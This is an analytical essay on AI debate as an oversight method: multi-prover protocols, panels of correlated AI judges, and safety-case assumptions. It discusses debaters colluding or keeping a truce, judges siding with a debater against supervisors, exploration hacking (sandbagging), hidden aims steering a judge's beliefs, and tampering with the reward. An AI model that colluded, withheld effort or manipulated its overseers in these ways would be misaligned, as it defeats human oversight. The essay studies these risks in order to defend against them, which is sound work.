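In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from the order of the points. There were 10,000 pairs, and the verifier's neural network was too shallow to tell all of them apart by itself. In the second, it had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. This experiment used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a copy in which GPT-4o mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o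 and the verifier was GPT-4o mini. The researchers fine-tuned both over eight rounds on the exchanges that had earned them a reward.

The table compares the two new protocols with a debate between opposed provers and with adp, an earlier protocol in which one prover sends a single message.

| Protocol | Class in theory | Comparing networks | Checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | NP | no improvement | modest improvement |
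| Debate | PSPACE | no improvement | modest improvement |
| nip | PSPACE | nearly perfect | accuracy up about 11% |
| mnip | NEXP | no improvement | accuracy up about 11% |

The protocol with the most power in theory did no better than the one with a single prover, and on the first task, comparing two networks, it did much worse. That task has a simple solution with one prover, in which the verifier picks a point in one network and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this method is harder to learn with two provers. We can therefore learn little from the task about problems that need a second prover, but it does show that complexity classes are a poor guide to what small neural networks will learn.

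On programs, mnip's one advantage was that it had the fewest test cases on which the verifier was wrong in all ten runs. This matters because repeating the questions can't correct a mistake that the verifier always makes.

The gain of about 11% is partly due to a weak baseline. The training method kept only exchanges in which the verifier had been right, so a verifier that already tended to reject programs came to reject even more. This hurt both the verifier without provers and the one that judged debates. In a debate, the prover arguing for rejection also had the easier job, because it needed to allege only one bug while its opponent had to defend the whole program.

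The researchers then replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training, starting with 80% and reducing the share to zero. The verifier without provers became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little, so the provers' advantage must have shrunk. Debate also became one of the best protocols at avoiding repeated mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separated allies help a verifier more than rivals do.

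It is also unclear whether mnip worked by comparing answers. In the two exchanges that Hammond and Adam-Day published for it, the verifier always asked the two provers different questions. After training, for example, it asked one prover to explain a loop and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. Both defended the program, and the verifier accepted it. If this is typical, the second prover mostly supplied more explanation, and the verifier did not use the cross-examination that the theorem depends on.

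Questioning debaters separately also doesn't answer the objection that debate trains AI systems to deceive. The researchers instructed the provers in these protocols to argue for accepting a program whether or not it was correct, and rewarded them for success. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this training teaches a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time.

### From formulas to ordinary language

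The formula check catches liars because no consistent false story exists: every assignment Alice and Bob could choose fails some clause. But most false claims in ordinary language can be supported by a consistent story. Human suspects give themselves away because they can't rehearse every detail of an invented dinner, but two copies of a model with the same instructions and random seed could invent the same waiter and dessert without rehearsing. Copies could therefore easily defeat the traditional test of an alibi, though they are harmless in the formula check.

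Separate questioning therefore works best when strict rules connect the answers. Suppose Alice and Bob claim that a program outputs 12, and the judge can ask for the contents of the computer's memory at any of 1,000 steps. Each step has to follow from the one before, so a wrong output requires an error in at least one step. But Alice and Bob can confine the error to a single step, which a judge who checks steps at random will rarely find. Babai and colleagues' encoding solves this problem for mathematical tables, but there is no obvious equivalent for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis. Li and colleagues' debate protocol instead rejects claims that a few errors could overturn.

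Honest provers must also be able to calculate the encoding's value at any point the judge chooses. The theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. Babai and colleagues showed that for problems in EXP, honest provers need only exponential time, but that is still far beyond any real system on large problems. A model that knows the right answer may therefore be unable to calculate the values needed to prove it.

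The method also requires honest provers to agree exactly. The formula check rejects a claim at the first mismatch because the theory assumes that honest provers don't make mistakes. Suppose *e* is 0.1, so that a lie causes a mismatch in one round out of 30, and that two honest models also disagree by accident in 5% of rounds. If liars make the same accidental errors, they disagree in about 8% of rounds. The judge can then no longer reject a claim at the first mismatch, and would need several hundred rounds to tell the two rates apart reliably. Liars who followed a script without errors would disagree less often than the honest pair.

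With free-form answers, the judge also has to decide what counts as a mismatch. Two honest experts might describe the same bug in different words, or emphasize different bugs. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, but make it easier for the liars to guess the expected answer.

Isolating the provers is also harder when the judge is a language model. In one debate that Hammond and Adam-Day published, the verifier began a question to one prover by referring to the other's explanation about sorting. This is harmless in a debate, where the provers are supposed to answer each other. In mnip, a question like this would reveal to one prover what the other had said, and one leaked bit is enough to defeat the formula check.

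## What does adding judges change?

A judge who already believes Alice's false answer may reject every argument Bob makes against it. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues thought that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge, and suggested giving better judges more weight. A designer could identify better judges by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority's, or by testing judges for cognitive ability and open-mindedness, which partly predict belief bias.

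### The jury calculation

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

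An average accuracy of 60% can combine questions where adding judges helps with questions where it hurts. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where most people start with the wrong belief. A majority vote of eleven judges then gets 99% of the first half right and 25% of the second, or 62% overall. The vote raises the average by only two points and lowers accuracy on the questions where judges most needed help. A dishonest debater that can choose its answer would look for those questions. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies such systematic errors as a weakness of debate.

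A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the designer should follow the best judge.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Suppose that eleven judges, each right 60% of the time, all cast the same vote on half the questions and vote independently on the rest. Their majority is right about 68% of the time (the average of 60% when they vote together and 75% when they vote independently), no better than five independent judges. Adding more judges could not raise this above 80%.

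Statisticians often summarize shared errors by an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the example *ρ* is 0.5, so the eleven judges count as 1.8. They are still as accurate as five independent ones, because the formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right.

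AI judges built from one model are an extreme case of judges with shared errors. Eleven copies given the same prompt and no randomness all vote the same way. With some randomness the votes differ, but the copies still have the same knowledge and blind spots. Repeated votes, like the eight that Kenton and colleagues collected from their judge, therefore reduce noise but not bias.

Reducing noise can help a lot. The post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 experiment in which debaters reveal parts of an image. With a fixed judge, debate barely beat combining the judge's verdicts on random selections from the image.

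Rewording the prompt does not make copies of a model independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt, and had them pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. On the main benchmark, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style.

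Using models from different companies as judges helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

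*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judge models from seven families on 1,000 questions from each of three language tasks. In the first two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the panel, its best member, and a simulation in which the same judges erred independently.

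| | Panel of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 72.0 | 71.8 | about 94 |
| Second task | 77.7 | 84.2 | about 92 |
| Third task | 88.7 | 91.2 | about 96 |

On the first task, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Differences in question difficulty, which the simulation allowed for, explained only a small part of the gap. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations.

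The problem of correlated errors seems to grow with the judges' ability. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong at the same time 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so voting added very little.

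Frontier and small models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier models. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models on general questions, at 91.5%, but more accurate on safety questions, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding weaker judges can therefore improve a panel's accuracy when the strong judges are unreliable, but reduce its accuracy when they are reliable.

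### Which judges do the debaters have to convince?

When a debate has one judge, only that judge's doubts matter to the debaters. Under majority rule with several judges, a debater gains nothing by persuading a judge whose vote cannot change the result. Suppose three judges must decide whether a town should approve a factory. Carol cares only about jobs, Erin only about pollution, and Dan about both. If Carol is certain to vote for the factory and Erin against it, the debaters, Alice and Bob, will both address Dan, the pivotal judge, and may never discuss what Carol or Erin would most need to know.

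If each debater were instead scored by its share of the votes, every vote would be worth the same, and the debaters would concentrate on whichever judges were easiest to persuade.

A panel also increases the effect of any argument that sways every judge. If each judge votes for Alice 60% of the time, an argument that raises this to 61% increases her chance of winning by one percentage point with a single judge, 1.7 with five and 2.2 with eleven. This applies equally to good arguments and to tricks that exploit a weakness all the judges share.

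When judges differ in their values, there may be no right verdict for the vote to find. Suppose the question is again where to go on vacation, and three judges rank the options like this:

- Carol: Alaska, Bali, Hawaii
- Dan: Bali, Hawaii, Alaska
- Erin: Hawaii, Alaska, Bali

Two of the three judges prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Hawaii, and two prefer Hawaii to Alaska. Whatever Alice proposes, Bob can name something that beats it. If they answer simultaneously, they are playing rock-paper-scissors, and their best strategy is to choose at random.

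Majority voting can also break the step in which a debate narrows to one disputed claim. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and harmless. Carol thinks it is both, Dan thinks it is only accurate, and Erin thinks it is only harmless. If Bob must pick one requirement to dispute, Alice wins by two votes to one whichever he picks. If the judges vote on the answer as a whole, Bob wins by two votes to one. The argument that one path can stand in for the whole tree relies on the judge having consistent views, but a panel's majority views may be inconsistent even when each judge's views are consistent.

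Random selection doesn't remove this difficulty, because the verdict then depends on the draw, as it can in human courts. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) cites a finding by Anwar and colleagues that juries drawn from all-white pools were significantly more likely to convict Black defendants than juries from pools with at least one Black member, whether or not that member ended up on the jury. UK AISI lists "plural and contested values" among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

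### Human and AI panels compared

The most direct test of panels in AI debate is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Carro, Mester and colleagues released in extended form in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each debater defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

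The researchers analyzed the answers of 507 people without expertise in these subjects. People chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in an online chat with other participants or with two AI models. Afterwards, the researchers formed 72 voting panels of three from participants who had read the same debate, and counted their votes.

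The AI panels needed judges who started out wrong about as often as right, so some judges were instructed to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In each panel, one group outnumbered the other by a single judge. The table shows accuracy in percent. The figures for the discussion groups are averages of individual answers, except where the group had to reach a consensus.

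| | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| One judge | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Three, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Three, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| **Copies of Claude Sonnet 4** | | | |
| One judge | 52.3 | 50.8 | |
| Three, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | |
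| Seven, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | |
| Three, discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Three, consensus required | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Seven, discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| **Various AI models** | | | |
| Seven, discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The majority votes of groups of people were nearly 20 points more accurate after the debate than before it. Most of this gain comes from the debate, since single judges gained 16 points. In the three experiments the groups came from, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, and the groups were right 62.5% of the time. That fits Condorcet's calculation, though 72 groups are too few to confirm it. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict in only two more groups.

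Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate. It mostly made the AI judges conform. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority adopted the majority's answer 54% of the time. Correct minorities did so more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

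Panels of different models did better, gaining six points in discussion, but they had lost three during the debate, so their net gain was small. The judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers did not test a simple vote among different models, the design best supported by Condorcet's reasoning.

The flat results for AI voting are weak evidence about AI judges in general, because the researchers implanted the errors through the judges' instructions. The vote usually followed what most of the judges had been told to believe. After the debate, panels of three were right 95% of the time when the majority had been correctly instructed and 12% of the time when it had been wrongly instructed. Changing one judge's instructions was enough to move a panel from one group to the other.

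Judges without implanted beliefs started with much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Weighting judges by confidence, a version of the 2018 proposal to give better judges more say, also looks safer with human judges than with AI judges. Keeping only the human judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. The AI judges' confidence followed their implanted beliefs, and those with false beliefs were less confident when they were right.

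### Can a debater and a judge work together?

In a zero-sum debate, Alice has a reason to expose Bob, but the payoffs don't give the judge a reason to listen to her. If the judge is an AI system with its own aims, it could side with Bob in return for something outside the debate, or all three systems could cooperate against the people supervising them. Alice would lose from a deal between Bob and the judge, but she could report it only to the judge.

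*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* hardly addresses this worry, as one of its authors, who shared the worry, conceded in an online discussion. One possible defense is to check that neither the debaters nor the judge could get much more reward by trying other strategies in training, since a system that is holding back would fail that check. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. The author also expected the judge to be much less capable than the debaters, because it needs only human-level ability in a narrower domain. Such a judge might be unable to manipulate its own training by avoiding the behavior that training would reinforce.

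A drawback of this reply is that a weak judge is also easier to fool, as Kenton and colleagues found. Their judge stayed fixed, so it could not learn to cooperate with Bob, but Bob could still learn what it would accept.

A judge can also favor a debater unintentionally. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. This favoritism should largely cancel out if the debaters are copies of one model, but if they are different models, the one more like the judge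 may start with an advantage.

A panel limits the damage one captured judge can do. Suppose one of five judges always votes for a lying debater, and the other four are each independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 48% of the time, compared with 68% if the fifth judge were like the others. With one captured judge out of eleven, the majority is right 63% of the time, compared with 75%.

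Averaging judges' scores can be more fragile than counting their votes. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show that a single corrupted judge can shift an average by any amount, and they propose a more robust way to combine scores. The simplest precaution is to restrict scores to a fixed range, so that one judge out of eleven can move the average by at most an eleventh of that range.

These protections assume that Bob can win over one judge without winning over the rest. If the judges are copies of one model, an argument or an offer that works on one will probably work on all of them.

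## Can two copies of one model collude in a zero-sum debate?

The two debaters are usually copies of one model. If each ignores the other's mistakes, whether by agreement or by habit, the judge learns less than it would from two independent opponents. Zero-sum rewards are supposed to prevent this collusion, since the debaters can't both gain from it. But these rewards may fail if the debaters never try pointing out each other's mistakes during training, or if they have learned to pursue a goal other than winning.

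### Why the debaters are usually copies

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for opponents of about equal strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally capable, but some imbalance can remain because one of them speaks first. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won 87.4% of the six-pixel debates when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. To correct for this, the judge could compare two debates, one in each order. The designer could also give one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points.

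Self-play also produces copies, which suit the suggestion that each debater could read the other's activations. Two copies presumably represent ideas in the same way, so Bob could understand Alice's activations. Irving and colleagues describe the result as one agent competing against itself. They add that training must treat these activations as fixed inputs, because it might otherwise adjust Alice's thoughts to steer Bob's. Bob could then spot Alice's lies, but this helps the judge only if Bob wants to expose them. The activations also give the debaters a channel that the judge can't read.

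### Why opponents have nothing to agree on

Suppose Alice and Bob have each given a flawed answer, and each has noticed the other's flaw. A debater who points out the other's flaw while the other says nothing wins 90% of the time. If both point out the flaws, or neither does, each wins half the time.

| | Bob objects | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice objects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Alice stays silent** | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

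Alice and Bob each gain 0.4 by objecting, whatever the other does, so a truce in which neither objects is not a Nash equilibrium. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them either, because each gets a reward of one half whether both object or neither does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. A truce isn't an equilibrium, so it can't be a counterexample to a theorem that a protocol succeeds in this sense. But such a theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers if training settles on a truce anyway.

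### What the reward can't detect

In self-play, both debaters follow the same policy, or rule for choosing what to say. Their average reward is one half whether they always object or never do. If neither ever objects, each verdict in the example is a coin toss. Training then reinforces whatever the winner said and discourages whatever the loser said. Over many debates these effects cancel out, so the reward doesn't push the debaters toward or away from silence.

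Once one copy objects, it wins 90% of the time instead of 50%, so on average training makes objecting more likely and the truce starts to break down. But this only happens if the policy produces an objection during training. If each debater objects in one debate out of a thousand, 10,000 debates will contain about 20 objections. If each objects in one out of a million, there is only about a 2% chance that 10,000 debates contain any. Even then, one objection in ten loses, so a single attempt might make objecting rarer still.

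Two copies of a model are unlikely to arrive by accident at a truce in which neither points out any flaws in the other's arguments, because language models criticize readily even before debate training. A truce about a narrow class of flaws is more plausible, particularly if the model rarely mentions them. Even then, the copies may object because they learned to do so in other settings.

The available evidence doesn't show debaters gradually ceasing to challenge each other. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, training made Bob less lenient and more prone to unfair criticism. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained copies of one model against each other. They at first suspected collusion on certain topics, but found that the debaters agreed less often on those topics than on others.

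### Copies that expect to choose alike

The argument against a truce assumes that Alice takes Bob's choice as given. But a capable model that knows its opponent is a copy might reason that the two will probably think alike and make the same choice. Each wins half the time whether both object or both stay silent, so on this view objecting gains nothing.

Suppose Alice believes that Bob will make the same choice as she does with probability *m*, and will otherwise stay silent. Objecting gives her an expected reward of

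0.5*m* + 0.9(1 − *m*) = 0.9 − 0.4*m*,

and silence gives her 0.5. She therefore gains 0.4(1 − *m*) by objecting. If *m* is 0.99, the gain is only 0.004, so any reason for preferring silence that is worth more than 0.4% of a win will keep her quiet. If she is certain that Bob will do as she does, the slightest preference is enough.

This reasoning is weaker when the debaters take turns. If Bob has already made his last statement, Alice can see whether he objected, and her own choice tells her nothing more about his. She would stay silent only if she were choosing one policy for all debates, including those where she speaks first.

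Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this reasoning either. It credits each objection with the extra reward it earned, so it trains a model out of this reasoning as long as the model sometimes objects. The risk is that a model already reasons this way when training starts and therefore never objects.

In a game analyzed by Sornwanee, a slight preference can settle the outcome when the rewards are tied. Three debaters answer a yes-or-no question in turn and argue for their answers. The person they advise ends up accepting the answer with more supporters and picks one of those supporters at random as the winner. If the first two debaters disagree, the third wins half the time whichever side it joins, so even a slight preference about whether the person is right decides its vote. The first two foresee this and give the answer the third would choose. All three therefore tell the truth if they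 slightly prefer the person to be right, and give the false answer if they slightly prefer the person to be wrong. Such a small preference made no difference in the version with two debaters.

### Opponents that share a goal

The designer chooses the reward, but training determines which goals the debaters learn. A system can learn to pursue a proxy that always accompanied the reward in training but differs from it.

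Suppose a judge awards the debate to Alice by pressing a button that sends a signal to a scoreboard. Alice might learn to want the button pressed, and Bob might learn to want no signal to reach the scoreboard. In training, these goals are exact opposites. But if the judge disconnects the button and then presses it, both debaters get what they want, so both could gain by persuading the judge to do this.

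Two copies of a model are more likely to have learned the same proxy, which makes this kind of alliance less likely. But copies might also learn to value the model winning instead of their own side winning. The model wins every debate whichever side wins, so copies with that goal would have no reason to compete. Training works against this goal by reinforcing what the winner said and not what the loser said, but this has an effect only if the two sides behave differently.

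Differences in belief can also create a common interest, as in Kovařík's example of a sweet that one enemy thinks is chocolate and the other thinks is poison. Suppose Alice is 70% sure that an experiment will succeed, and Bob is 70% sure that it will fail. If they could arrange for the result to decide the debate, each would expect a 70% chance of winning, so both would prefer this to a judge who is equally likely to choose either. Copies start with the same beliefs, which rules out most such bets, but their beliefs might still diverge during a debate if each becomes convinced by its own arguments.

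Debaters can also tamper with the reward. *The “AI Debate” Debate* discusses a debater that tricks the operator into doing something outside the debate that then settles it in that debater's favor. Alice needs no partner for this, and Bob has a strong reason to warn the operator because he would lose. But if Alice can alter the system so that both of them win, Bob no longer has that reason.

Irving and colleagues thought that early attempts at manipulation might be easy to notice, for example if one debater started winning whenever it moved first. They conceded that this would not help if the first successful attempt freed the system from control. They also noted a tension between two things that make the system safer, debaters staying honest throughout training and debate being able to correct a sudden large defection. If only the debaters' honesty protects the system, a large disturbance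 would probably go uncorrected. A designer therefore can't count on one debater to stop the other from tampering, and has to secure the system as if there were only one.

### Winning while pursuing something else

A hidden aim doesn't have to conflict with winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, start from the fact that there are usually many ways to win a debate. In their model, a debater's payoff is

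*Φ* + *λΨ*,

where *Φ* measures success in the debate, *Ψ* measures progress towards some other aim, and *λ* is the weight on that aim. The debater looks for the strategy with the highest payoff among those that still win often enough.

In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause. The verdict is correct and each of her statements may be accurate, but the judge ends up with a belief about the cause that nobody tested.

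The mathematical result concerns a debate in which Alice estimates a probability at each step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge any estimate. Both work from random samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice can bias her estimates slightly in one direction and still pass his checks almost as often as she would with unbiased ones. The information this bias reveals grows in proportion to the number of steps, up to the total there is to reveal.

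Even in the most favorable case, the proof guarantees safety only for a bias of less than 1/2,400, so a debater would need millions of steps to make a hint clear. Debaters arguing in ordinary language probably have much more room to hint through their choice of evidence, but the theorem does not cover this.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob also challenge a lean that persists over a window of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out over a long window, but a constant lean does not. In a debate where Alice is right, she still wins at least 60% of the time if she reports without bias, but at most once in 150 debates if her lean is large enough to show up over the window. A window four times as long reveals a lean half as large, but gives the judge more work.

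This remedy depends on Bob using it. Holland and colleagues assume that he is honest, but if he is a copy of Alice, he may have the same hidden aim and lose something by exposing her. Copies that make the same choices also win half the time on average, whatever they choose. The reward for winning then gives them no reason to prefer fighting to a truce, so a shared aim can determine which they choose, however little weight they give it.

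### Silence without intent

Two copies of a model may raise no objections in a debate even if they are not colluding. They may both have missed a flaw because they learned the same things, or they may have seen it and expected the judge not to understand it.

| Why neither debater objects | Has the model noticed the flaw? | Would objecting raise its chance of winning? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
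| Shared blind spot | no | yes, if it could find the flaw | a different model as opponent |
| Collusion | yes | yes | training that forces objections to occur |
| Weak judge | yes | no | a better judge |

A shared blind spot can reduce the judge's accuracy as much as deliberate collusion. Suppose a model notices 60% of the errors in a certain kind of argument. An equally good opponent whose mistakes were independent would catch 60% of the errors the first model missed, while a copy would catch hardly any. Different models also shared many errors in the tests of AI judges, so replacing one copy with a different model would close only part of this gap.

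Training may also correct collusion more easily than blind spots. Colluding debaters give up reward that they know how to earn, so a strategy they can already play would do better. Debaters with a blind spot may already be playing as well as they can. The debate can then be at an equilibrium for players of their ability, and more training on the same kind of debate might not change anything.

One way to distinguish collusion from ignorance is to ask the model about a disputed step outside the debate and reward it for the right answer. If it finds the flaw there but never mentions it when debating, ignorance doesn't explain its silence. Failing to find the flaw doesn't prove ignorance, because the model could be concealing its knowledge in both settings.

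### What the debate safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Its developer would train the agent through debate and keep training it in use. The argument then needs four claims to be true:

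1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Collusion between the debaters threatens the first claim. At a global equilibrium, neither debater could do better with any other policy, while a local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. If further training brings little improvement, that is evidence of a local equilibrium. But two copies that collude by not objecting to each other's arguments would also improve little with further training, although either could win far more often by objecting.

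The researchers therefore need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. This is more practical than trying to detect bad intentions, because the developer doesn't have to define scheming or infer it from a model's behavior.

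Marie Davidsen Buhl, the safety case's first author, posting as Marie_DB, gave the same answer to a reader worried about debaters colluding. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could earn more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that further exploration wouldn't significantly increase reward is also evidence against collusion. She added that the team was "only gesturing at" ways to get such guarantees and didn't know whether any would work.

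Her reply is sound for the truce in the example, where silence gives up 0.4 of a win. It is weaker if the truce covers only rare cases. If the debaters stay silent about flaws that come up in one debate out of a hundred, objecting would raise a debater's average reward by only 0.004. A check that can detect only gains above 0.01 would miss this, and the pair would count as an approximate equilibrium. Irving and colleagues had already conceded that debaters' behavior near an equilibrium is uncertain, and that their hope for honesty there was "far from a solid argument."

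The safety case allows for some remaining errors by limiting what the agent can do. The agent would work in an offline data center that the company resets regularly, and the researchers assume that each remaining error is as harmful as it could be. A rare truce is then tolerable if it would take many errors to cause serious harm, but not if a single error could be disastrous. The safety case covers only the first situation.

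They acknowledge that their evidence for the first claim is thin. To support the idea that training can find the equilibrium, they point out that Stackelberg equilibria are easy to compute in small games whose moves fit in a table, but they note that debate is not such a game. Their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger is "mostly a hunch." In the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, they write that they know very little about how serious the problem is or how to prevent it.

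### An attempt to train the protocol

The researchers wrote the safety case with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator protocol in mind. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at an AAAI symposium, describes an attempt to train language models to debate under this protocol.

Guan and Hou used questions about long reading passages. Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and were trained separately. In each debate, Alice broke down the claim that a given answer was correct, Bob estimated how likely each part was to be true, and Alice chose which part to break down next. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final part by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained Alice and Bob for up to 100 rounds, updating Bob every round and Alice every fifth round.

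Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her policy hardly changed. In a sample debate by a model with three billion parameters, Alice's subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50%, although he could read the passage. Training a model with eight billion parameters for 120 rounds took four days and gave no better result.

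Guan and Hou conclude that models cannot necessarily learn equilibria that have good incentives. They regard the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence shows only that small models failed to learn the game from noisy rewards. Guan and Hou themselves list model size, shallow debates and poor subclaims as likely causes. They describe some of the outcomes as uninformative equilibria, but a policy that barely changed during training may not be an equilibrium.

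The experiment provides even less evidence about collusion. Guan and Hou trained Bob to match the stronger models' verdicts on each subclaim, not to beat Alice, so the two didn't have opposed payoffs. An honest Bob would also estimate 50% if he had no idea whether a subclaim was true. The result still weakens the safety case's first claim, because a developer needs training to get close to an equilibrium, and falling short is a problem whatever the reason.

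### How a designer might break a truce

Using different models makes each debater less sure that the other will do as it does, which is the source of the problem. In the earlier example, Alice gains 0.004 of a win by objecting if she is 99% sure that Bob will do as she does, and 0.2 if she is 50% sure. Different models also share fewer blind spots. But one of them may be stronger, and they are more likely to differ in their beliefs and in the proxies they have learned, and these differences let opponents gain together. The case for mixing models is therefore strongest when the designer is worried that debaters will stay silent, and weakest when they might act outside the debate.

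Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests using a diverse set of models and training them all on the best attempt any of them makes. One model's objection would then teach the others to object. If each of five models had an independent 10% chance of making a certain kind of objection during training, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them made it. Copies would add much less, since they would probably all ignore the same flaws.

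Training against a pool of past opponents takes fewer resources. Irving and colleagues proposed it for a different problem, the cycles in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. They noted that the first version of AlphaGo trained against a pool of earlier versions but later ones did not, and that a pool is not guaranteed to work. If two copies have stopped challenging each other, a pool helps only if it includes an earlier version that would object.

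If such versions exist, a pool would also let the designer detect silence from win rates. In self-play, two silent copies each win half their debates, but against a pool in which one opponent in five objects, a silent debater in the example would win only 42%. The lower win rate would not by itself teach the debater to object, because training must sample an objection before it can reinforce one.

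One way to address that problem is to train debaters intensively to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about, as Redwood Research recommends. The designer can then reward a debater for finding the right flaw without relying on the judge or waiting for a debater to raise an objection by chance. It is unclear whether debaters trained this way would also point out flaws that no person knows about, which are the ones debate is meant to catch.

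Exploration checks are the most general remedy but the least developed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If he soon starts beating her, the two had not reached an equilibrium. In the example, a Bob who learned to object would lower Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. But if Bob began as a copy of Alice with the same habit of not objecting, he might never try it, and the pair would wrongly pass the test. The test would be more reliable if Bob were trained separately or first trained on planted flaws.

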